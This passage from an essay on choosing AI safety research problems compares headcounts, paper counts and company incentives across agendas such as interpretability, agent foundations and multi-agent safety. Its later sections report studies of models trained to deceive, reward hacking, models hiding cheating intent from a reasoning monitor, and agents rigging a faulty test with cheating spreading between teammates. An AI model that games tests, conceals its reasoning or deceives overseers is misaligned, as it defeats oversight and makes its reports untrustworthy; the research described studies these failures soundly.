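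McAleese's table also marks MIRI's agent foundations team of 10 as closed in 2024. Before the closure, the field had 18 FTEs, so one new researcher would have increased its size by 5.6%, compared with 12.5% afterwards. Taken at face value, this means agent foundations became more than twice as good a bet because the institute that had worked on it longest gave up. The formula avoids this absurd result only if the user treats the closure as evidence about tractability and lowers that score. Some of the ten also wanted to continue. Demski was looking for funding to do so, but a list of organisations omits people like him once their employer closes their team.

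### Outputs per research agenda

The 2025 shallow review of technical AI safety sorts a year's papers and blog posts into about 70 research agendas. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* (2025), the compilers started with more than 3,000 links. These included every preprint that mentioned "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. A language model filtered the links, and people then checked and reclassified what was left. About 800 made it into the review, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The compilers attribute the rise both to growth in the field and to a more thorough search.

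The review lists 44 outputs for sparse coding, an interpretability method that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can understand, and 10 for agent foundations. That ratio of about four is much lower than the 15 from McAleese's staff numbers, but it compares one branch of interpretability with something closer to a whole field. The review's 14 interpretability agendas have 202 entries in total, including some that may appear twice. The review also lists separately three agendas closely related to MIRI's 2014 topics: agents that can trust their successors, concepts that different minds might share, and a mathematical theory of learning agents. Including these gives agent foundations 30 entries. Depending on where one draws the boundaries, interpretability is therefore about four times (44 to 10), seven times (202 to 30) or twenty times (202 to 10) as crowded.

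The review gives a much larger number, more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", for teams at AI companies that work on iterative alignment. The compilers use this term for adjusting a trained model step by step until its outputs improve. McAleese's table credits four companies with 90 people in total, so adding these teams would nearly double its total. Whether they belong there depends on what the count is for. These employees make models behave more as users intend, and one extra outsider would add very little to that work. Few of them are likely to be working on how to supervise a system more capable than they are, so their number is weak evidence of how crowded that problem is.

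The compilers tried to include early-stage work, but admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that somebody can already write a paper about. This bias can mislead anyone looking for neglected problems, because a question that nobody has managed to formulate will look neglected even if twenty people are working on it in private documents.

The review also contained errors. A commenter from the company AE Studio complained about the entry for its agenda, "Neglected Approaches". The entry linked to the correct three outputs, but the titles shown belonged to no real work, and it listed a critique that did not exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had caused the errors and did not know how many other entries had the same fault. The compilers said they had written the review themselves and used language models only for certain tasks. The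 wrong titles don't change the number of outputs, but they suggest that the manual check was less thorough than the method implies.

### Conference papers

The newest counts come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how AI safety research deals with racial harm. Silva and Oduro had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,182 safety papers, with the yearly number rising from 34 to 1,282. Interpretability had 761 papers, red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) 422, and alignment training 398. At the low end, agent foundations had 37, safety in groups of AI systems 19, scheming and deception 14, and control 2.

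Agent foundations accounted for six of 34 safety papers in 2020 (17.6%) and about eight of 1,282 in 2025 (0.6%). Its share fell because the rest of the field grew, while its own output stayed about the same. The number of papers, not the share, is what matters to someone deciding whether to join.

Silva and Oduro's count of two papers on control is misleading for a different reason. The shallow review lists 22 outputs on control in 2025 alone, and McAleese counted 11 FTEs. Silva and Oduro excluded workshop papers and gave each paper one main topic. A lot of safety research also appears as preprints and blog posts that never reach a conference's main programme. Their count is better evidence of which problems academic reviewers accept papers on than of where people spend their time.

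The definition of safety changes the totals even more. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers on safety and ethics from twelve conferences, and counted general work on reliability as safety. Silva and Oduro used a narrower definition, focused on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. Their collection included 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers, and their first screening classed only 27% of these as safety, with 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. For 2025, *Brainrot* (2026) reports more than 2,000 safety papers at top conferences, about 12% of the papers examined, while Silva and Oduro report 1,282, or 6.4%.

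Almost any safety problem can look crowded or empty depending on how broadly it is defined. Neither a broad nor a narrow definition is wrong in itself, but someone using a count to choose a problem should include only papers whose work they would otherwise have to do themselves, or that make further work on the specific problem they have in mind less valuable.

### Does academic work make alignment less neglected?

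In 2020 Gavin Leech, who later worked on the shallow review, argued that people in the field had underestimated how much relevant research others were doing. He found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, since late 2018, and knew of 37 who worked on alignment full time. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Even if only a tiny fraction of their work helps align advanced systems, that fraction could match everything the dedicated researchers do.

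Leech calculated the fraction like this:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI research aimed at making systems more capable, and CS is the part of that work that also makes present systems safer. S is the share of research aimed directly at the safety of present systems, and SL is the part of present-day safety work that will carry over to advanced AI. He then discounted the academic contribution by 80%, because people trying to solve a different problem usually help less with this one.

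Some invented numbers illustrate the model. Take 90,000 academics, 90% of them working on capabilities and 2% on present-day safety. Suppose that 5% of the capabilities work also improves safety, and that 10% of the combined safety work carries over to advanced AI. The relevant share is then 0.65%, or 585 people. After the discount, they count as 117 dedicated researchers, roughly the size of the dedicated field at the time. If only 1% carries over, they equal about 12. The conclusion depends heavily on the carry-over rate, which nobody has measured, and Leech warned readers not to trust the averages his model produced. He still thought AI safety was extremely small compared with the investment in capabilities, and that its priority as a cause probably should not change.

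One commenter thought the discount should be much larger, and guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. Leech had named nine useful academic contributions from two decades, but had also written that two results from the dedicated community in a single year seemed more significant. The commenter thought this fitted badly with his claim about how productive the two groups were. Leech replied that the nine were only examples he had happened to come across. Another critic was unsure whether research loses 10% or 98% of its value when researchers do not have the risk from advanced AI in mind. If the loss is near 98%, persuading academics to work on the problem deliberately would be very valuable.

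Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that most causes benefit from work in neighbouring fields, so the ranking changes only if AI safety benefits more than other causes do. Leech agreed, but said the absolute level still mattered to people inside the field, who need to know whether thousands of newcomers are coming.

The reply most relevant to choosing a research problem distinguished substitutes from complements. Debate and amplification, two proposed ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, are substitutes, so if one works, it matters less that nobody pursued the other. Robustness and having the right goals are complements. A system with the right goals that fails under attack is still dangerous, as is a robust system with the wrong goals, so researchers have to solve both problems. Thousands of academics working on robustness do not make up for having nobody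 work on goals. An overall headcount for alignment, however large, therefore doesn't show whether any one necessary part is neglected.

Leech was right that the academic literature was large. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched for safety terms in a map of science that groups papers by how they cite each other. They read samples from the groups they found and kept eight, which contained 15,197 papers. About 6,150 of these were in groups on robustness, 5,000 on interpretability and 4,000 on reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be. The largest group had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A typical example is a photograph with changes too small for people to notice that cause a model to name the wrong object. Toner and Acharya judged 96%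 of the papers in this group relevant to AI safety, but their definition of safety covered unintended behaviour in any AI system. They did not test whether the results would help to align more capable systems, which is the part of Leech's argument that needs support.

Universities still published more than companies in later counts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which drew partly on a 2024 survey of company papers, counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025. Six American universities produced 795 of them, and five AI companies produced 383. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, and had largely left research on bias to academics. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes issues after release, such as persuasion, misinformation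 and medical use.

Ranking by citations reverses the order, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each having far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues also note that companies increasingly keep findings to themselves, so published papers understate how much work company staff are doing. An academic who sees few papers on a problem cannot conclude that few people are working on it, particularly if the problem affects a product.

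### Present effort, adequate progress and future effort

Counts of people and papers measure only one sense of "neglected". In 2020, for example, Andrew Critch scored neglect by whether technical progress on a problem had been adequate. Leech and 80,000 Hours also consider how much effort others will contribute in the future.

Adversarial robustness is crowded by one of these definitions and neglected by another. It was among the busiest subjects in AI safety, with thousands of papers by 2022, but progress was slow. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote that year that no model had reached human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple image dataset. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) still lists it among the challenges researchers have not fully solved.

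In the formula, neglectedness should measure only the amount of effort spent on a problem. If thousands of papers have brought slow progress, another 1% of effort will probably achieve little, and this should lower the problem's tractability score. Calling the problem neglected because progress has been inadequate raises its rank because of evidence that should partly lower it. Inadequate progress does show that the problem still matters, but this should be counted under importance.

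Future effort is harder to judge than present effort and can matter more, since a newcomer may take years to become useful. Alignment training was already crowded by the time the 2025 counts were available. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that papers on preference alignment, which trains models on people's choices between answers, had passed 200 a year. A spring 2026 review of AI safety hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year, more than three times McAleese's count of the entire technical workforce. Not all of them will stay, and the field is short of senior people to supervise them. But if even a quarter find posts, just a few of them could, within months, crowd a problem that now has eight researchers.

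McAleese fitted a curve in which the number of technical safety staff grows by 21% a year. One of his readers estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40%. If both figures are right, alignment is becoming more crowded for individual researchers even as it becomes more neglected relative to work on AI capabilities.

### The ratings of 2022

Hendrycks and Woodside applied the three-factor test to individual research problems in 2022, as part of a series of essays on what they called pragmatic AI safety. They chose problems that researchers could study through experiments on machine learning systems, preferably without making those systems more capable. Each problem received one to three points on each factor, with three points for the most important, most neglected or most tractable:

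| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honesty | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Better decisions by political leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden "Trojan" behaviour | 3 | 2 | 2 |
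| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Hendrycks and Woodside's neglectedness scores rest on rough impressions. They mention "a handful of people" working on power-averseness, which means training a model not to acquire more power than it needs, and nobody working on automated moral philosophy. Both receive three points, even though the difference between no researchers and five is enormous in the formula. For anomaly detection, they compared citations. The best-known paper on it had somewhat more than 1,000, while one on adversarial robustness had over 10,000. They also wrote that power-averseness offered plenty of easy early results because almost nobody had tried, so the lack of earlier work contributed to both its tractability score and its neglectedness score.

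Three years later, there was still almost no work on power-averseness. The shallow review lists no agenda for training models to avoid power. The closest entry has 10 outputs and is mostly about using formal models to predict behaviour such as power-seeking. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts how many agendas would help with each of 13 basic difficulties if they succeeded. It counts eight for the tendency of very different agents to seek resources and protect themselves, 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values, and 29 for goals that a system learns in training and then applies wrongly elsewhere. It counts none for the difficulty that a plan to prevent an AI catastrophe may be too complex for people to check. These figures are the compilers' best guesses, and an agenda counts the same whether it has two researchers or five hundred.

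Moral decision-making is harder to score because the subject changed. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted models that could represent ethical theories and weigh them. By 2025 the shallow review listed 11 outputs on written specifications and constitutions, and 13 on shaping a model's character. This work also tries to make models behave well, but it starts from rules or traits that developers choose. If this work can replace the original idea, the problem is no longer neglected. But if models need to understand ethics to handle situations their developers never foresaw, the original problem may be about as neglected as it was in 2022. Cooperative AI stayed small on every count, with 11 FTEs in McAleese's table and 19 conference papers in six years. The shallow review listed 24 outputs on aligning several AI systems at once.

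Honesty became crowded fastest. The shallow review lists 11 outputs on detecting lies, 9 on finding out what a model knows but does not reveal, and 13 on testing for deception. Its compilers matched 26 agendas to the danger that a very capable system could fool its supervisors. Silva and Oduro counted 14 conference papers on scheming and deception, which suggests a much smaller subject, but they counted interpretability separately, and many methods for detecting lies examine a model's internal workings. Hendrycks and Woodside had expected the growth, writing in 2022 that it was easy to interest machine learning researchers in honesty and that the problem would probably not stay neglected for long, while power-averseness would make AI systems less useful to companies and armies. Both problems still got three points because the score was based on how many people were working on them at the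 time.

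## Predicting which problems AI companies will solve anyway

The commercial-default argument is that people outside AI companies should choose problems by forecasting what the companies will pay for. Companies need products that work reliably, obey the law and do not cause scandals, so they will fund safety research that helps with this whether or not anyone else does. An outsider who joins that research mostly duplicates results the companies would have reached anyway, or brings them forward a little. Outsiders can therefore do more good on important problems that companies have no reason to solve. In 2022, a forecast of what companies would fund might have shown that honesty would attract far more researchers than power-averseness.

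The three-factor formula can account for companies' future work by using the number of researchers expected in future instead of the present number. Suppose ten people work on a problem and companies will soon assign another 90 to it. If returns are logarithmic, a newcomer's work is worth a tenth of what it would be without the companies' researchers. If there is only a 50% chance that the companies will assign them, the expected value of that work falls by 45%. At a 90% chance, it falls by 81%. A forecast therefore has to be fairly certain before it outweighs a large difference in importance.

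Whether AI companies will solve a problem depends on more than how much they spend on it. They must also work on the version of the problem that matters for more capable systems, solve enough of it in time, and share the results with competitors who need them. A funder who predicts only the spending correctly could abandon a problem that nobody will solve.

### Ten forecasts from 2020

Critch made unusually explicit forecasts of this kind. He rated ten research areas by how much they would help prevent AI from posing risks on the scale of human extinction. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. All scores are out of ten, and he called them entirely subjective.

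| Research area | Aim | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Learn what people want in a form that can guide an AI system | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keep systems working when conditions differ from those in training | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several agents together by trial and reward | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
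| Agent foundations | Define what agents and decisions are | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stop systems causing unintended effects as they do a task | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Improve how people and machines work together | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Make automated decisions fair | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Use algorithms to turn individual preferences into group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
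| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their systems do | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The neglect scores measure how far technical progress falls short of what he thought was needed. They leave out the "buzz" around an area, though he noted that buzz can predict progress because it draws people in. Under this definition, he scored human-robot interaction 5, 4 and 3 even though it was already an established field, because he wanted most AI researchers to move into it. For readers who wanted to shape a small field early, he suggested 4, 3 and 2 instead.

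Critch's reasons for expecting neglect to fall were mostly commercial. Companies cannot release products that fail when conditions change, so they would pay for robustness. Advertisers had long needed to learn people's preferences. He thought multi-agent reinforcement learning would keep growing because interacting agents give one another useful training tasks. On interpretability, he expected many companies to find that they could not improve their products quickly without understanding them better. He saw no similar pressure for work on agent foundations, where about half of the world's progress came from MIRI and academic work had hardly grown.

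These are reasons to expect companies to work on an area, but the scores are supposed to measure progress. A zero for preference learning in 2030 implies that the area will have made all the progress it needs, and demand from advertisers doesn't show that it will. Commercial use also counts against an area twice. Critch gave preference learning one point for helpfulness because he expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers and sell them things. If he was wrong about how companies would use the research, both low scores are in doubt.

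### Problems involving many people and many AI systems

Two of the three areas that Critch rated most helpful, accountability and computational social choice, deal with groups of people. He had developed his reasons for favoring such areas in a longer paper with Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which classified research by how many people delegate tasks and how many AI systems they delegate them to. Most technical work that researchers cited as relevant to catastrophic risk concerned one person and one system.

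Critch and Krueger doubted that the world would stay simple once someone had worked out how to make one AI system serve one person. Outsiders would want a share in controlling any powerful system, and its creators might quarrel over how to use it. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and rival groups would have reason to build their own systems. The methods developed for one system and one person would soon have to work in a world of many systems serving people who disagree.

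It is less clear that researchers need to prepare for this in advance. People have sometimes coordinated well without special technical tools. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of CFCs, 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. But competing firms' trading algorithms helped cause the "flash crash" of May 2010. Critch and Krueger did not try to settle which precedent AI would follow. They concluded that it was wise to study the technical challenges before society became unstable enough to need the answers. This is a good reason to start some research early, but it doesn't establish how much, and they declined to rank the 29 research directions they described.

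The commercial-default argument is another reason to prioritize these problems. Users know whom to blame when a product fails them, but when products from several companies interact and harm a bystander, it may be impossible to say whose fault it was. Critch argued that harm is easier for legal systems to punish when one party is responsible, and he expected research on side effects to remain neglected partly for that reason.

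He also thought that outsiders could change companies' incentives. Lawmakers seldom demand something that looks technically impossible, and companies can more easily dismiss a demand when the methods for meeting it are ten years away rather than one. Researchers who develop those methods early make regulation more feasible, and regulation then gives companies a reason to invest. A forecast that companies will ignore a problem could therefore prove false because outsiders believed it and started working on the problem themselves.

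### What three companies published

Four years later, in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They took the papers from the companies' websites and from a preprint server, where they searched for safety terms in the titles of papers whose first author worked at one of the companies. They assigned each paper to one category.

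Companies keep some of their research private, so the survey also examined their incentives. For each category, Delaney and colleagues asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. The table lists some of the considerations they thought would matter.

| Category | Papers | Share | Incentives for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
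| Human feedback | 31 | 39% | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Impresses potential recruits and may lead to better designs |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Opens up high-stakes uses such as surgery and driving |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Governments increasingly require them |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Could make agents less capable and less valuable |
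| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Makes products more dependable |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Does little for current products |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Helps to remove personal data, as privacy law can require |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | May bring bad publicity, new regulation and legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Blame for failures is hard to assign, but agents that cooperate are useful |

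They also found no papers on AI control, but thought that companies would take it up if outsiders showed it was promising.

The first four categories account for 69 of the 80 papers, which broadly fits Critch's expectation that companies would take care of preference learning, robustness and interpretability. But interpretability may have grown for a different reason from the one he gave. Delaney and colleagues thought that customers would hardly notice it, that its economic benefits were indirect, and that progress might hasten burdensome rules on explaining AI decisions. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, so they suggested that the company's values and history might explain the number of papers better than commercial incentives. If so, the forecast was right partly because of the convictions of one company's founders and staff, which nobody can infer from market demand.

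Even a category with a large share of company papers may include work that companies neglect. Human feedback, the category with the most company papers, includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes chatbots more useful almost at once. It also includes debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, but this was not yet ready for use in products. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on techniques that bring quick benefits, so an outsider might still find plenty to do in this category.

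Safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, are a clearer exception to the argument that commercial incentives will lead companies to do the work anyway. Companies have good reasons to develop these tests but also an incentive to make them easy to pass. Independent testers may have the same incentive if companies prefer to hire lenient ones. Delaney and colleagues concluded that governments and philanthropists might do well to fund evaluations regardless of how much companies spend on them.

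Some readers objected to the count itself. In *IAPS*, a post about the survey, Stein-Perlman (2024) called paper counts crude because they ignore quality. A commenter complained that the human feedback category included almost any paper about aligning a model after its initial training. The commenter also named three interpretability papers from Google DeepMind that the search had missed, though adding them would raise interpretability's share only from 24% to 27%.

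Missing a few papers matters more in categories where the search found one or none. Google DeepMind had already built Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation in groups of agents, but the search missed it, partly because titles such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the search terms. Assigning each paper to a single category could also hide work. Delaney and colleagues' discussion of power-seeking included an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, though they noted that it overlapped with model organisms. The zero for multi-agent safety and the 1% for model organisms are therefore low estimates of what the companies were doing.

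### Three predictions of continued neglect

Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies' incentives would not shift strongly towards safety by design, model organisms or multi-agent safety. These areas might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics supported them.

Safety by design means building AI so that there are strong theoretical reasons to expect it to be safe. It includes agent foundations, computer emulations of the human brain, and systems that come with mathematical proofs about their risks. The prediction looks right so far for agent foundations, which was still a very small field in 2025. Critch had also expected it to remain the most neglected of his ten areas. But by the time of the survey, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had committed £59 million to work on mathematical guarantees. An outsider who considered only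 company incentives would have overestimated how neglected that work was.

Model organisms of misalignment are models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it. Biologists use mice in a similar way when experiments on people would be too difficult or dangerous. In one experiment, models trained to deceive generally continued to do so after standard safety training. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had reasons to avoid such work. Journalists might report that a company was building deceptive AI, regulators might use the results as evidence for new rules, and a court might find a company negligent if it had known about a danger. Small faulty models also teach a company little about how to improve its products.

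Companies nevertheless published research of this kind in 2025. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites examples from two companies on reward hacking, in which a model earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how reward hacking during the training of commercial models can lead to emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow bad habit also misbehaves elsewhere. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a monitor that read models' written reasoning to catch them cheating on coding tasks. When they added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, models under strong optimisation kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

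This work carries the risks that the survey described whether or not the researchers planted every fault. Both companies publicised evidence that training can produce models that cheat or deceive. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered model organisms, might continue this work against its incentives, but they made no such exception for OpenAI. Their prediction was therefore partly wrong, though two studies are too few to tell whether the topic's share of company research has grown much beyond 1%.

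One likely cause is that the analysis left out the values of staff and leaders, because it was unclear how those values would affect the choice of topics and because growing profits might weaken them. That simplification was reasonable for companies in general, but poor for a field in which a few motivated people can start a research programme.

Companies' incentives may also have changed once they were selling agents that write software, because an agent that rigged its tests was then a defective product as well as a warning about future systems. The effect on regulation was never certain either. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that a company that tried and failed to produce a misaligned model would have evidence that alignment was easier than people feared and that new rules were less necessary.

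Researchers outside the large AI companies also helped start work on the subject. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a language model on a narrow task could make it broadly misaligned. The Anthropic study of emergent misalignment followed in November. This sequence is what we would expect if early outside work makes a problem easier for companies to take up, though Anthropic might have done the research anyway. A funder who followed the survey's advice in 2024 could have made a good grant even though companies later entered the field.

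### Multi-agent safety and the spread of cheating

Multi-agent safety deals with harm that arises when AI systems interact. They may fail to cooperate, collude against people's interests, or together cause harm that none would have caused alone. Delaney and colleagues were less sure of their prediction here. They knew about Google DeepMind's earlier work and expected companies to become more interested as they sold more systems that act on their own. But they doubted that this would overcome the difficulty of deciding who was to blame.

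Companies began to build systems out of many agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that a multi-agent team at OpenAI contributed to its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anthropic's coding tool could pass parts of a job to subordinate agents, and one version of xAI's Grok ran several agents on the same task. These examples support Critch's forecast that multi-agent research would attract plenty of effort. He had also doubted that researchers in the area would pay more attention to its effects on society.

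On that point he was too pessimistic about at least one company. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* warned that agents might come to interact with one another more than people interact with each other or with agents. Existing institutions assume that people can supervise events at human speed. The company had begun to study the subject but still had "a lot of uncertainty" about what would happen at scale.

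Three months later, Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, showed how much was still not understood. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code always failed this test, and the instructions forbade agents from rigging their code to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

In the first experiment, only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record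 and no such sentence.

Examples had a much larger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but didn't prevent it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw them in the record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody marked any work as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

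The spread had limits. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was only 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Warnings from honest agents also helped if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

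Most of this evidence comes from a single OpenAI model, which ran about four-fifths of the agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of flaw. The results do not show how often such outbreaks happen in real use, but they do show that a model can look safe when researchers test it alone and then behave badly in a group, with no change to the model or the rule against cheating. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during safety tests, a step companies could add to their existing evaluations.

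The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 complicate the case for treating this as a separate problem. The model always followed the rule, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test all 84 times. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain the results. If so, training individual models better could prevent some failures that appear only in groups, and companies have good reason to do this because customers do not want teams of agents that fake their results. But the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Another 2026 study found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

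The experiments also left out much of what worried Critch and Krueger. All the agents in a team had the same task and rule, so there were many AI systems but no people with conflicting aims. The live agents in the team and network experiments also all ran on one company's model. Testing how rival companies' systems behave together when their users want different things could require the companies to cooperate. Delaney and colleagues warned that companies might hesitate because of trade secrets, coordination costs or competition law. Outsiders who can rent access to several companies' models avoid some of these obstacles, so for them such testing is a more promising part of multi-agent safety than preventing one company's coding agents from copying each other's cheats.

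## Tractability and the case for studying present-day systems

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein called a problem tractable if people could start on its mathematics before anyone had designed an advanced AI. Two years later, a group of machine learning researchers instead judged problems by whether they could run experiments on the systems they already had. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five problems as "ready for experimentation today". Four of its six co-authors, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, were also Open Philanthropy's technical advisers that year and doubted the importance of MIRI's agenda.

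Both standards favour problems that people can start on immediately, but not the same problems. A mathematician can work on how an agent should come to trust a more intelligent successor, even though nobody in 2016 had an agent to test the answer on. Someone who wants to know whether a game-playing program will exploit a fault in its score can train one and observe what it does.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

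Amodei and colleagues were concerned with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain each problem and suggested simple first experiments.

| Problem | How the robot could go wrong | A first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | Have an agent move a block past vases that nobody told it to avoid |
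| Reward hacking | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision | Let an agent distort its own perceptions in a simulated world |
| Scalable oversight | It cannot ask people about every stray object before throwing it out | Show the agent its reward in only 10% of practice rounds |
| Safe exploration | It tries a new way of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Build toy worlds with dangers that a careful agent could predict |
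| Distributional shift | It uses harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | Check whether a speech recogniser knows when noise has made it unreliable |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argues that talk of superintelligence can lead to needless speculation, and predicts that the basic difficulties it lists will become more important as AI improves.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not limit itself to neglected problems. Safe exploration was arguably the most studied of its five problems and already had thorough reviews, so it would probably have failed MIRI's test for uncrowded problems. Researchers had done less on side effects and reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues suggested that this might be because an agent has to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. If so, experiments on the simple agents of 2016 could easily fail to reveal the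 danger.

The new standard counted against most of MIRI's 2014 topics, because decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection gave experimenters little to test. It also counted against work on any danger that appears only once a system can outwit the people testing it. Error tolerance and value specification did better, because researchers could study both in learning agents.

MIRI itself opened a second line of research in 2016, on the assumption that advanced AI might resemble existing machine learning. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presented the agenda, which was written by Taylor and colleagues (2016) and covered eight areas. Its condition was stricter than readiness for experiment, because solutions had to work on systems far more capable than any that existed. They therefore could not depend on a system failing to discover a fact or think of a strategy.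 For example, a robot that leaves its off switch alone only because it has not worked out what the switch does would fail this condition, however well it behaved in the laboratory.

### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In November 2016, Christiano argued more fully for concentrating on existing methods. He called an AI "prosaic" if it could match human behaviour but had required no new insight into how intelligence works. He concluded that aligning such a system should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

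He started from the view that prosaic AI was reasonably likely. He put the chance above 10% because learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of thought.

He then argued that nobody would know how to align it. Developers would most likely train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for achieving something easy to measure. An AI that ran a company for profit might become better than any human organisation at making goods, extortion and influencing governments. Its owners would have no ready way to make it pursue what they really valued. They would not learn how by building the system, since that would involve no fundamental discovery about intelligence.

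Christiano's next premise was that the problem was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be once the AI existed, because the available alignment proposals depended little on details such as a model's architecture. He also argued that waiting to learn those details could speed up researchers' work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. If p is 25%, researchers who bet on that design now do useful work one time in four, so waiting could make them at most four times as efficient.

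The possibility that powerful AI would arrive soon strengthened the case for studying present-day systems. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later. This is an argument from neglectedness, since less work would have gone into the problem by then. If early arrival has a probability of 20%, its weight is 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival, so early arrival accounts for about 71% of the expected value of present work. Christiano also thought early AI was more likely to be prosaic. Even if it wasn't, he expected it to share many techniques with prosaic AI, so some of the research would carry over.

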